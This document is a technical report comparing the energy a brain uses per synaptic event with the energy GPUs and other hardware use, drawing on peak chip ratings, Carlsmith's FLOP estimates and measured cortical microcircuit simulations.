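**Leakage** is current that flows through transistors even when they are not switching. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* puts the energy loss at about 10^-18 joules per transistor every 100 picoseconds, or 10 billionths of a watt. At that rate, the H100's 80 billion transistors would leak 800 watts, more than the chip's rated power, so the average transistor on a GPU must leak less. Designers can use slower, less leaky transistors where speed doesn't matter, and can cut power to idle parts of the chip. The remaining leakage continues even while the arithmetic units wait for data.

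**The rest of the machine** is not included in the GPU's rated power. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, gives roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, including its ordinary processors and network switches. The GPUs account for 130 to 166 kilowatts of that, at 1,800 to 2,300 watts each, so about 30% goes to everything else in the rack. Counting the whole rack raises the energy per 8-bit FLOP from 0.13 to 0.18 picojoules. If cooling equipment outside the rack used another watt for every ten that the rack used, the figure would be 0.20 picojoules.

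### Fetching a number compared with multiplying it

Multiplying a 4-byte (32-bit) number uses 1.31 picojoules. The energy needed to fetch the number depends on where it is stored.

| Location of the number | Energy to fetch 4 bytes (picojoules) | Equivalent in multiplications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8-kilobyte memory on the chip | 3.8 | 3 |
| HBM3e, at 3.44 picojoules per bit | 110 | 84 |
| HBM2 | 175 | 134 |
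| DDR3 or DDR4, the memory of ordinary computers | 650 | 500 |

These figures assume that the memory delivers only the four bytes requested, but GPUs fetch data from memory in blocks of 32 bytes. If a program needs only four of those bytes, HBM3e uses about 880 picojoules to supply them, roughly the energy of 670 multiplications. Even this is an underestimate, because *RPU*'s figure for opening rows of memory cells applies to programs that read long runs of neighbouring data. A program that reads scattered data opens more rows for the same number of bytes.

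Horowitz (2014), in *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*, drew attention to this imbalance with figures for a 45-nanometre process that engineers still cite. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives them as 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules for a floating-point operation, 10 to 100 for a cache read, and 1,300 to 2,600 for reading 64 bits from off-chip memory. The 4.6 picojoules per multiply-accumulate in the paper on spiking networks mentioned earlier evidently comes from the same table.

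Since then, the energy for a 32-bit multiplication has fallen from 3.7 picojoules to 1.31. Ordinary memory still needs about 1,300 picojoules per 64 bits, the bottom of Horowitz's range. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs 350 or less, mainly because it is much closer to the processor.

### Why matrix multiplication hides the cost

If every FLOP required a separate access to off-chip memory, no GPU could come near 0.7 picojoules per FLOP. GPUs can achieve their ratings because neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which use each fetched number in many FLOPs.

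Multiplying two N×N matrices takes about 2N³ FLOPs, because each of the N² results needs N multiplications and N additions. The chip loads the two matrices and stores the result, a total of 3N² numbers. For N = 1,000, that is 2 billion FLOPs and 3 million transfers, or 667 FLOPs per transfer, provided all three matrices fit in on-chip memory. Transferring a 16-bit number to or from HBM3e uses 55 picojoules, which adds 0.08 picojoules to each FLOP.

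Multiplying a matrix by a single list of 1,000 numbers takes 2 million FLOPs, but the chip still has to load the million numbers in the matrix, and it uses each in only one multiplication and one addition. Fetching data now adds about 27 picojoules per FLOP, more than 300 times as much as before and about 170 times the energy of the arithmetic.

Chip designers count on programs using each number many times after loading it from memory. The H100 can load 3.35 trillion 8-bit numbers per second and do 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit FLOPs per second, so a program must use each number about 590 times to keep the arithmetic units busy, and about 900 times on Rubin. In Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA added an extra 256 kilobytes of fast memory to each processing block so that programs could reuse numbers without fetching them again.

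Language models get much of their reuse of numbers loaded from memory by serving many people at once. When a model writes text, each of its stored numbers is used in one multiplication and one addition per word fragment per user. An H100 working at 8 bits would have to process nearly 300 users' requests together to reach 590 FLOPs per number loaded. With one user, it would spend almost all its time waiting for memory.

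Irregular lookups, which simulations of spiking neurons make, are the worst case because the program uses each number once and the numbers are scattered in memory. If an H100 used only four bytes of every 32-byte block it read, its memory could supply about 105 billion numbers per second. With one addition per number, the chip would run at 1/640 of its rated speed for 32-bit arithmetic. Each addition would then take between 880 picojoules, counting only the memory, and 6,700 picojoules, if the whole chip drew its full 700 watts.

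### Rated power, actual power and real workloads

A chip's rated power is the limit that its power supply and cooling must handle. The actual draw depends on the program and on settings the owner can change. Chu and colleagues describe two default settings for Rubin, at 1,800 and 2,300 watts. The higher one raises the power of the whole rack by 20%, but performance rises by much less. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, and the energy a transistor uses to switch grows with the square of the voltage. Several large operators already run their GPUs below the maximum for this reason and because electricity is scarce.

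Dividing peak FLOP/s by a realistic power figure can therefore mislead too. NVIDIA's page for Rubin describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, and rates it at 700 quintillion 8-bit FLOP/s, which works out to 0.14 picojoules per FLOP for the entire building. But 40,000 GPUs fill about 556 racks, which at 190 kilowatts each would draw 106 megawatts before any cooling. The GPUs would have to run below full power at least some of the time. Since the 700 quintillion is 40,000 times the peak rate of one GPU, the data centre would probably not reach it within the power limit.

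Real AI workloads fall well short of peak, by an amount that varies with the task. NVIDIA writes that peak FLOP/s alone does not limit modern workloads, which also depend on memory and on communication between chips. In its Blackwell data sheet, NVIDIA projects the output of a language model with 1.8 trillion parameters that has to produce a word fragment for each user every 50 milliseconds. The projection is 116 fragments per second per GPU for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips and 3.5 for the H100. Blackwell's peak is 10 quadrillion dense 4-bit FLOP/s, so each fragment takes at most 86 trillion FLOPs. If the work per fragment is the same on both chips, the H100 does at most 300 trillion FLOP/s, or 15% of its dense 8-bit peak.

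The projection comes from the company selling the newer chip, and its strict time limit favors a rack with fast links between its GPUs. With more time per fragment, the H100 could serve more users at once and would do better. If it drew its full 700 watts under the projection's time limit, each 8-bit FLOP would use at least 2.3 picojoules, compared with a rating of 0.35.

NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that Rubin racks did up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell Ultra racks on recorded sessions of AI systems writing software. Peak FLOPs per joule again improved much less, by 1.4-fold at 4 bits and 2.1-fold at 8 bits. NVIDIA ran the test itself, and the 30-fold figure is for the most favourable setting. If the result holds, nearly all of the gain came from faster memory, faster links and better software, which reduced the time the chips spent waiting.

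## How many floating-point operations a synaptic event is worth

An H100 uses 0.7 picojoules per FLOP at its peak 16-bit throughput, and the brain uses between 0.02 and 2 picojoules per synaptic event. Comparing the two requires an estimate of how many FLOPs one synaptic event is worth. The usual estimate is one multiply-accumulate, or just one addition. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, gives a range of 1 to 100 FLOPs.

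### The argument for one operation

A spike affects the receiving neuron by raising or lowering its voltage, and one number, the synapse's strength, represents how much. A program can therefore multiply the strength by the incoming signal and add the result to the neuron's running total, which is one multiply-accumulate. The argument also assumes that fairly low-precision arithmetic is enough and that a synapse needs no arithmetic when no spike is arriving.

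Because spikes are all or nothing, a simulation can skip the multiplication and just add the synapse's weight, which takes one FLOP. Artificial neural networks need both operations because their signals are graded numbers, which researchers sometimes liken to firing rates. This probably doesn't raise the count per spike, because a real neuron has to fire several times to convey a rate. If ten spikes convey one number, the two FLOPs of a multiply-accumulate come to 0.2 per synaptic event.

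Low-precision arithmetic is probably enough to simulate synapses. Estimates of the information in a synapse's strength range from a quarter of a bit to about 5 bits, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch put the resolution of a neuron's voltage at 6 or 7 bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. Lower precision reduces the energy a GPU needs per operation, and an 8-bit FLOP uses 0.35 picojoules on an H100 and 0.13 on Rubin.

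### What the simple count leaves out

Synapses release transmitter at random. To simulate this, a program has to draw a random number for each event and compare it with the synapse's release probability, which ranges from under 0.1 to over 0.9 for a single release site. A simple random-number generator takes about six integer operations, so this adds little computation. Simulations may not need this step, because most network models use the average effect of a spike and omit the randomness. The computational neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that it is an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways.

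The current through a synapse also takes time to rise and fade, and whether two inputs overlap can decide whether the neuron fires. In 2010 the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated 40 FLOPs per spike for modeling this rise and fade, and at least 10 more for learning. Simulations can avoid most of the 40 when many synapses on a neuron produce currents that fade at the same rate, because the program can add the currents into one fading total and update it once per step. This doesn't work for channels whose flow depends on the local voltage, such as NMDA channels.

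Many synapses become weaker or stronger for a few hundred milliseconds to a few seconds after use, which neuroscientists call short-term plasticity. A program can simulate this by storing the time of the last spike and one or two other numbers for each synapse, then calculating at the next spike how far the synapse has recovered. Carlsmith thinks 1 to 10 FLOPs per event would cover various models of this. Fetching the extra numbers probably uses more energy than the arithmetic. At HBM3e's 110 picojoules per 4-byte number, fetching one number uses as much energy as about 160 FLOPs at the H100's 16-bit peak.

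The assumption that silent synapses need no arithmetic affects the total most. A program can account for silence without visiting the synapse, because an absent spike adds zero to the neuron's input, and the neuron's voltage drifts back towards rest in an update that the program does for the whole neuron anyway. An IBM team's cortical simulations, described in 2009, updated neurons at every time step and synapses only when spikes arrived. Silence still carries some information. If a neuron fires once a second on average, and its activity in each millisecond is independent of the rest, a spike carries about 10 bits and the silent milliseconds in a second carry about 1.4 bits in total.

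A program that updated every synapse in a human brain every millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. That is 1,000 to 10,000 times what it would need if it updated synapses only when spikes arrived and neurons fired 0.1 to 1 times per second. Updating at every step would be necessary only if a synapse changed between spikes in ways that the program couldn't compute afterwards. Electrical synapses, which pass current directly from one cell to another, may well need an update at every step. Each would then take as many updates as 1,000 chemical synapses that receive one spike per second, so electrical synapses could matter even if they were very rare. Carlsmith adds no FLOP/s for them, mainly because neuroscientists seem to treat them as minor.

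Dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about what a neuron does with its inputs. A dendritic branch can amplify inputs that arrive on it together, so a neuron may add up its inputs in groups, transform each group's sum, and then add the results. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that this can't add much arithmetic because dendrites are tree-shaped. Carlsmith gives the example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs, counting 1 FLOP per addition and 10 per transformation. Adding all the inputs in one place takes 1,010 FLOPs, while ten branches with 100 inputs each take 1,120. A tree can't have more such branches than inputs, so the arithmetic can grow by a factor of at most about 11.

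That limit assumes that the program processes all 1,000 inputs at every step. If each input delivers only one spike a second, the neuron receives one event per millisecond on average. Recalculating 100 branches every millisecond, at 10 FLOPs each, would then take 1,000 FLOPs per event. The program could avoid most of that work if it could skip the branches where nothing had changed.

Models that predict a neuron's output from its inputs differ widely in how much computation they need to account for dendrites. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues explained 94% of the variance in a detailed model neuron's output with a two-layer network, which takes little computation, compared with 82% for a single layer. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer network to predict another detailed model neuron with millisecond precision. Carlsmith estimates that this network uses about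 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron, or 2 × 10^21 for 100 billion neurons. At 10^14 synaptic events per second, that is 20 million FLOPs per event. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA channels from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

The 20 million figure is weak evidence about what a synaptic event contributes. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network could be enough, and they were predicting the behavior of a model neuron rather than a living cell. Also, something that takes a large network to predict doesn't necessarily have that network's abilities. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which can't do what the supercomputer forecasting it can do.

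Learning adds FLOPs because it changes the strengths of synapses. The classic rules strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the spikes of the two neurons it connects, and take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Training an artificial network by gradient descent, which adjusts each strength in the direction that reduces the network's errors, takes about twice as much arithmetic as running it. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi's model gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't erase old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that this takes 2 to 30 times as many FLOPs as a model with one variable per synapse.

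Many biological changes are also rare. Over two weeks, adult mice lost and formed only 3 to 5% of the spines, the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit. Carlsmith allows the same 1 to 100 FLOPs per event for learning, though he calls this one of his largest uncertainties because nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist he consulted, suggested that the brain may also tune its ion channels, which far outnumber synapses.

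Carlsmith adds no floating-point operations for the brain's other signals, most of which are slower or less precisely aimed than spikes. A neuron may need several hundred spikes to release one vesicle of neuropeptides, which are larger messenger molecules. The human brain has about as many other cells as neurons, but by one estimate each non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

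### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith calls this way of adding up the brain's parts the mechanistic method, and gives it more weight than his three others. He assumes 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. At 1 to 100 FLOPs per event, that comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and the neuron models he thinks adequate for determining when cells fire fall in the same range. He chose the figure of 100 to leave a margin above Sarpeshkar's 40, not from a measurement, and he says that his low and high values are neither principled nor fully independent.

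The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computation required to the whole brain. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) applies it to the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's job, which he took to be detecting edges and motion, with 10^9 calculations per second. The rest of the brain is equivalent to between 1,000 and a million retinas, depending on whether one scales by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy, so the whole brain would need 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. Estimates based on deep neural networks that predict the retina's output are 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina and 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. The two retina estimates differ by a factor of at least 10,000, so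 the method does little to narrow the range.

Carlsmith's limit method calculates an upper bound from the brain's power consumption and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. His communication method, which he discusses only briefly, starts from how much information moves around the brain.

He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 10^21. He compares the estimate to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not the fewest that would do. He also assumes that the computer has all the memory and memory bandwidth it needs. That is reasonable for isolating the arithmetic, but it leaves out fetching data, which uses most of the energy when a program looks up scattered numbers.

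Many earlier estimates were higher, partly because they were based on higher firing rates. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. According to Rathi's (2022) summary in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Kurzweil assumed in his 2005 book that the brain has 10^16 synaptic events per second and that each takes 1,000 calculations. Copying every component would therefore take 10^19 calculations per second, while 10^16 would be enough to do what the brain's regions do. With 10^14 connections, 10^16 events per second means that every synapse receives 100 spikes per second, over 100 times Lennie's highest estimate of the average rate, 0.94. At one spike per second, Kurzweil's 1,000 calculations per event would give 10^17 calculations per second, the top of Carlsmith's range.

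Olin-Ammentorp's 2025 paper still uses one multiply-accumulate per event. At two FLOP each, its 70 to 700 trillion events per second would take 1.4 × 10^14 to 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, well inside Carlsmith's range. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) considers measuring future populations of AI systems by their basic operations but mainly counts individuals. He notes that a count of operations is useful only to someone who knows "what different numbers mean".

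### Copying a synapse and doing its work

The number of FLOPs "equivalent" to a synaptic event can mean the number needed to copy the synapse or the number needed to do the useful work it contributes. Simulating a brain requires the first number, while a machine that recognises faces needs only the second, which could be far lower. For example, if a hundred noisy neurons all carry the same signal, a program can replace them with one number. Carlsmith estimates FLOPs for the useful work, since he asks what it would take to match the brain's performance at tasks. His range of 1 to 100 FLOPs per event therefore fits only simulations that leave out most of the biology.

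The useful work is hard to measure because neuroscientists don't know what most of the brain's circuits are for. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor that they could observe and manipulate as they liked. The methods revealed interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully describe how the chip organises its processing.

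One objection to counting the FLOPs needed to copy a synapse is that imitating a process usually takes more computation than the process itself performs. Ions flow through a channel without doing any arithmetic, so the FLOPs needed to describe the flow overstate what the synapse computes. The same method overestimates what computer chips do. The H100, for example, has 80 billion transistors. If 1% of them switch on each cycle of a 1 GHz clock, and simulating each switch takes one FLOP, copying the chip would take 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 800 times its 16-bit rating. Carlsmith lists overestimates of this kind among his reasons for thinking that the brain may need less than 10^13 FLOP/s.

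The energy a GPU needs to copy synaptic events is the right figure for estimating how much electricity a simulated brain would use, because the simulation has to do that copying. The objection applies when the figure is used to compare the general efficiency of brains and GPUs, because it measures the energy one device needs to imitate the other's parts.

Reversing the comparison shows how unfair it can be. A person who takes 10 seconds to multiply two numbers uses about 200 joules, because the brain runs on 20 watts the whole time. The H100 uses about 10 picojoules per 32-bit FLOP, so by this measure the person uses 20 trillion times as much energy. Counting only the 5% that hard thinking adds to the brain's consumption gives 10 joules, which is still a trillion times as much. These ratios reflect how badly suited brains are to multiplication, and GPUs may be badly suited to imitating synapses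 in the same way. The two cases aren't symmetrical, though, because GPUs are much better at imitating synapses than people are at multiplying.

### Counting edges or tasks instead

Counting the connections a brain or computer follows avoids having to convert synaptic events into floating-point operations. Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measures how fast a computer can follow links through a large network. Engineers developed it because FLOP/s is a poor measure of how fast a machine moves data. The benchmark times a search that spreads through a large random network until it has covered every link. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates the brain's TEPS by treating each spike at a synapse as one traversed edge. It multiplies 180 to 320 trillion synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, giving 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. Sequoia, the fastest computer on the benchmark in 2014, reached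 23 trillion.

An edge here is a synaptic event, so the brain uses 0.03 to 1.1 picojoules per edge. If a network is too large for a GPU's on-chip memory, the GPU has to fetch at least one scattered number from off-chip memory for each edge. On an H100, each fetch takes 880 to 6,700 picojoules if the chip uses only four bytes of each 32-byte block, which is 4,400 to 33,500 times the brain's mid-range figure of 0.2 picojoules. This gap is much larger than the one for arithmetic, and it doesn't depend on how many FLOPs a synapse is worth.

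AI Impacts' estimate in traversed edges per second (TEPS) counts only signals between neurons and assumes that a spike carries about as much information as one step of the benchmark. The benchmark's networks also differ from the brain's. The largest had about 2 trillion nodes with 32 links each, while the brain has about 100 billion neurons with 3,600 to 6,400 links each, counting both incoming and outgoing ones.

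AI Impacts has also used TEPS to estimate the brain's FLOP/s, an example of Carlsmith's communication method. In a small sample of computers, it found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or nearly 600 FLOPs per synaptic event. The 600 figure mostly reflects how much arithmetic engineers build into computers relative to communication, and there is no particular reason for a synapse to have the same balance.

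Energy can also be compared per completed task, which requires no assumptions about what happens inside the GPU or the brain. Carlsmith reports that the image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10^9 FLOPs to classify an image, and that people can recognise about ten images per second. At the H100's peak rating, the network would use 0.7 millijoules per image, while a person's whole brain uses 2 joules. If the visual cortex, which holds perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, used 10% of the brain's power, it would use 0.2 joules per image. The GPU would therefore use roughly 300 to 3,000 times less energy per image.

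That comparison makes the GPU look better than it should. The chip wouldn't reach its peak rating, the network sorts small pictures into only 1,000 categories, and it makes mistakes that people don't. The visual cortex also does much more than classify images. Still, the result is the opposite of the one from comparing synaptic events, so whether GPUs or brains use less energy depends on what one counts.

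### The gap from peak ratings

Given the number of FLOPs needed to simulate a synaptic event, the formula from the start of this report gives the energy gap between a GPU and the brain. The table assumes 0.7 picojoules per FLOP and shows how many times more energy than the brain a GPU would use for each synaptic event.

| FLOPs per event | Brain uses 2 pJ per event | Brain uses 0.2 pJ per event | Brain uses 0.02 pJ per event |
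| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 35 | 350 |
| 100 | 35 | 350 | 3,500 |

The GPU uses between 0.35 and 3,500 times as much energy as the brain. The number of floating-point operations per synaptic event and the brain's event rate each contribute a factor of 100 to this range, so better measurements of human firing rates and synapse numbers would narrow it as much as a better theory of synapses.

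Comparing total power gives the same ratios. At the H100's peak efficiency, GPUs would draw 7 watts to supply Carlsmith's lowest figure of 10^13 FLOP/s and 70 kilowatts to supply his highest of 10^17, which are 0.35 and 3,500 times the brain's 20 watts. His best guess, 10^15 FLOP/s, is almost exactly what one H100 can do at 16 bits while drawing 700 watts, or 35 times the brain's power.

Other assumptions would shift the whole range. With Rubin's 8-bit rating of 0.13 picojoules per operation, the gap would run from 0.07 to 650. With the 12 femtojoules that one extra synaptic event takes in Lennie's budget, rather than a share of the brain's total power, it would run from 58 to 5,800.

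A simulation that adds up spikes one at a time has to run on the GPU's general-purpose units. At the H100's 10 picojoules per 32-bit FLOP, it would use 5 to 50,000 times as much energy per synaptic event as the brain, or 5 to 500 times as much if each event took a single addition. The GPU matches the brain's efficiency only if the programmer can turn the spikes into dense matrix arithmetic, and spikes are poorly suited to that because almost all synapses are silent at any moment.

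## Energy per synaptic event measured in simulations of cortex

Measuring the energy used by a running simulation avoids having to estimate how many FLOPs a synapse is equivalent to. The lowest figures so far for a full-size model of cortical tissue are around 10 nanojoules per synaptic event, and most machines use far more. Ten nanojoules is about 50,000 times the brain's mid-range figure of 200 femtojoules.

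### The cortical microcircuit benchmark

Almost all comparable measurements use the model of one square millimetre of cortex described earlier, which Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. It has four layers. Each layer contains a population of excitatory neurons, which push the cells they contact towards firing, and a population of inhibitory neurons, which push them away from it. Every neuron follows the same two equations:

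τm × dV/dt = −(V − E) + R × (Isyn + Iext)

τsyn × dIsyn/dt = −Isyn

V is the neuron's voltage, E its resting voltage and R its electrical resistance. Isyn is the current from its synapses, and Iext is a steady current that represents input from the rest of the brain. The constants τm and τsyn set how quickly the voltage and the synaptic current fade. Each arriving spike adds the synapse's strength to Isyn after a delay that averages 1.5 milliseconds for excitatory synapses and 0.75 for inhibitory ones (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019, *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*). When V crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and V drops to a reset value. The model has no dendrites, no random release of transmitter and no learning.

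This model became the standard partly because of its size. Earlier models were scaled down, with too few synapses per neuron, which changes how a network behaves. Larger models are less densely connected, so this one already has about the hardest mix of connections a simulator will have to handle. When it came out, computers needed several minutes to simulate one second of its activity.

A machine's result counts only if the simulation is accurate. The model's wiring is random, so two correct runs don't produce the same spikes, and the test has to compare statistics instead. Senk and colleagues recommend comparing how often each neuron fires, how irregular the gaps between its spikes are, and how strongly pairs of neurons fire together. The distributions of all three should overlap with those from a trusted program. The accuracy run should cover 15 minutes of biological time, because correlations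 specific to this model can be distinguished from chance correlations only in long runs. Ten seconds is enough for measuring speed and energy.

A program can take shortcuts and still match the test's reference closely. Even a mean-field theory, which describes the average activity of whole populations and contains no individual neurons, reproduces the first- and second-order statistics of the model's activity. One design regenerates each connection from a random seed when needed instead of reading it from memory. Senk and colleagues rely on researchers' good will to use simulators that could store individual, changeable synapses, and ask them to declare it if they don't. Regenerating connections wouldn't work for a copy of an actual brain, because its synapses depend on what that brain has learned.

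The benchmark's rules for the energy formula at the start of this report require measuring power at the wall socket, including any network equipment that links the computers. They count only the energy used while the simulated network is running, and exclude the energy used to build the network or cool the room.

### Results from CPUs, GPUs and specialised chips

The table shows the main results. SpiNNaker is a machine the University of Manchester built to simulate spiking neurons, and the RTX 4090 is a consumer graphics card. FPGAs are chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. The IPU is an AI processor from the company Graphcore. The real-time factor is computing time divided by biological time, so a lower factor means a faster simulation. Average power is the energy used divided by the computing time.

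| Machine | Energy per event (nanojoules) | Real-time factor | Average power (watts) | What the power figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 Intel CPUs in 12 servers (2018) | 9,940 | 2.5 | 3,900 | Servers, metered in the rack |
| V100 GPU (2018) | 470 | 1.8 | 245 | Whole computer, partly estimated |
| SpiNNaker, 12 boards (2019) | 601 | 1 | 550 | Whole system at the wall, with fans and network switch |
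| RTX 4090 GPU (2023) | 74 | 0.27 | 260 | Whole workstation, estimated afterwards |
| 35 FPGAs (2023) | 48 | 0.05 | 920 | FPGA boards with their memory |
| 4 Graphcore IPUs (2026) | 13 | 0.044 | 290 | The four processors only |

The researchers estimated the V100's power indirectly because they didn't have physical access to the machine. They took the wall-socket power of a computer with a different GPU, subtracted that GPU's own power reading and added the V100's. The GPU runs were also slightly more demanding, because they generated the background input as random spikes while the others in the table used a steady current. On SpiNNaker, random input raised the energy per event from 601 to 628 nanojoules.

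Average power differs by a factor of 16 across the machines, and energy per synaptic event by a factor of about 750. Much of the improvement comes from speed. The computers with the V100 and the RTX 4090 drew nearly the same power, but the newer one ran almost seven times faster and so used about a sixth of the energy.

The 2018 CPU figure comes from the fastest run. A run on only three servers used less energy, 5,820 nanojoules per event, but took nearly twice as long. By 2022, a single server with two 64-core AMD processors needed 330 nanojoules per event, less than the V100 had four years earlier. Comparing an old CPU result with a new GPU one and attributing the difference to the type of chip is therefore misleading. It is also unclear how much of the progress came from newer chips and how much from better software, since most of the studies changed both. The exception is SpiNNaker, whose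 energy per event fell about tenfold between 2018 and 2019 on the same hardware.

The IPU figure is easy to rework from the numbers that Schöfmann and colleagues report:

11,362 joules / (222.6 million spikes × 3,880 synapses per spike) = 13.2 nanojoules

The run covered 15 minutes of biological time in about 40 seconds. The processors' power sensors measured the energy, and a monitoring program read them every tenth of a second, so the measurement excludes the server that controls the processors. If that server and the power supplies drew another 300 watts, the figure would be about 27 nanojoules per synaptic event. Generating the table that each core uses to find its synapses took 130 seconds, and the measurement excludes that energy too.

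The only lower figures for the full benchmark in their comparison are from Lindqvist and Podobas. In 2024 they reported 21 nanojoules per synaptic event for one Intel FPGA running slightly faster than real time, or 9 nanojoules counting only the chip's programmable circuits.

### The gap from measurement

The table divides each machine's energy per event by the brain's, for the three event rates used earlier.

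| Machine | 10^13 events per second (2 pJ) | 10^14 events per second (0.2 pJ) | 10^15 events per second (0.02 pJ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 Intel CPUs | 5 million | 50 million | 500 million |
| SpiNNaker | 300,000 | 3 million | 30 million |
| V100 | 235,000 | 2.4 million | 24 million |
| RTX 4090 | 37,000 | 370,000 | 3.7 million |
| 35 FPGAs | 24,000 | 240,000 | 2.4 million |
| 4 IPUs | 6,600 | 66,000 | 660,000 |

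On the middle estimate, the machines from 2023 and later use between 66,000 and 370,000 times as much energy per event as the brain. At its peak ratings, an H100 would use 3.5 times as much energy per event as the brain if each event took one FLOP, and 350 times as much if each took 100.

The lowest event rate, 10^13 per second, reduces every gap in the middle column tenfold. At that rate, however, a brain's neurons would fire about once every ten seconds, whereas the benchmark's neurons fire 3.2 times a second. A model that fired less often would use more energy per event, because the energy that a computer uses regardless of spikes would be divided among fewer events. Rhodes and colleagues measured SpiNNaker's energy use over 12-hour periods and found that the machine used 4.93 kilowatt-hours when switched on and idle, about three-quarters of the 6.59 it used when running the benchmark.

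Comparing energy per synapse per second avoids relying on an estimate of the brain's event rate. Human neocortex uses 8.8 watts and has about 330 trillion synapses, or 27 femtojoules per synapse per second. The IPUs used 12.6 joules per second of biological time for 300 million synapses, or 42 nanojoules per synapse, which is 1.6 million times as much. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the IPUs because the benchmark's neurons fire about 20 times as often as Lennie's estimate for human cortex, 0.16 spikes per second. If the model fired at Lennie's rate, the ratio would be 80,000 if its energy use fell in proportion, and still 1.6 million if its energy use didn't fall at all. A real machine would fall somewhere in between, so the brain's low event rate probably helps computers less than the first column of the table suggests.

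Senk and colleagues expect future FPGA systems to use about 10 nanojoules per synaptic event, compared with 19 to 760 femtojoules in the brain. They describe the remaining gap as five to six orders of magnitude, but the ratio of these figures is 13,000 to 530,000, so the low end is closer to four orders.

### What happens in each time step

A simulator of this kind advances the whole network in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Each step has four phases, which Schöfmann and colleagues call update, collocate, communicate and deliver.

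In the update phase, the program calculates every neuron's new voltage and current and records which neurons crossed the threshold. The two equations are linear, so it can do this exactly with a few multiplications and additions per neuron. All 77,000 neurons need this in every step, whether or not they have received spikes, but the work is simple and runs in parallel. The update phase was the shortest on the IPUs.

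On average, about 25 of the 77,000 neurons fire in each step. In the collocate phase, the program gathers their identity numbers from across the machine into short lists. In the communicate phase, it sends the lists to every core that may hold target neurons. It must do this every step because some synapses have a delay of only 0.1 milliseconds, so a spike in one step can affect a neuron in the next.

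The deliver phase, the longest on the IPUs, turns 25 spikes into about 96,000 synaptic events. For each event, the program looks up the synapse and adds its strength to the target neuron's running total for the time step when the spike is due to arrive. Processors normally save time and energy by applying one instruction to several numbers at once, but the IPU's cores handle these additions one at a time, because each goes to a different address that the program can only work out after reading the synapse.

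The work is also spread unevenly. Four IPUs run about 35,000 threads (separate streams of instructions), which each process 2.7 synapses per step on average. The busiest thread has about 18, according to Schöfmann and colleagues' simulation of the workload, and the others wait for it. A step takes 4.4 microseconds, or about 8,000 clock cycles, though each thread does only a handful of additions. Each core can access any number in its own memory in six cycles, without the slow off-chip fetches that hold up ordinary processors.

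Adding processors can increase the energy per synaptic event. In *Real-time cortical simulations*, Simula, Pastorelli and colleagues (2018) timed a simulation of ten seconds of activity in a smaller network of 20,480 neurons and 23 million synapses, using Intel processors linked by a fast interconnect.

| Processes (copies of the program working in parallel) | Time taken (seconds) | Share computing | Share communicating |
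| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 31.5 | 98% | 1% |
| 32 | 9.2 | 70% | 23% |
| 256 | 237 | 7% | 92% |

Every process sent a message to every other one in each simulated millisecond, so going from 32 processes to 256 multiplied the number of messages by 64. The messages were small, at 12 bytes per spike, and the time was spent starting and receiving them. If every process drew the same power, the run with 256 would have used about 200 times as much energy as the run with 32, for the same result. Schöfmann and colleagues saw a milder slowdown when they used eight IPUs instead of four, with the simulation's speed falling from 22.7 times real time to 15.6 at best.

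### Thousands of unused operations

The RTX 4090 is rated at 450 watts and has a peak speed of about 83 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s, which is 5.4 picojoules per FLOP. At that efficiency, the 74 nanojoules it used for one synaptic event would be enough for about 13,700 FLOPs. At the H100's 10 picojoules per FLOP, the same energy would be enough for 7,400.

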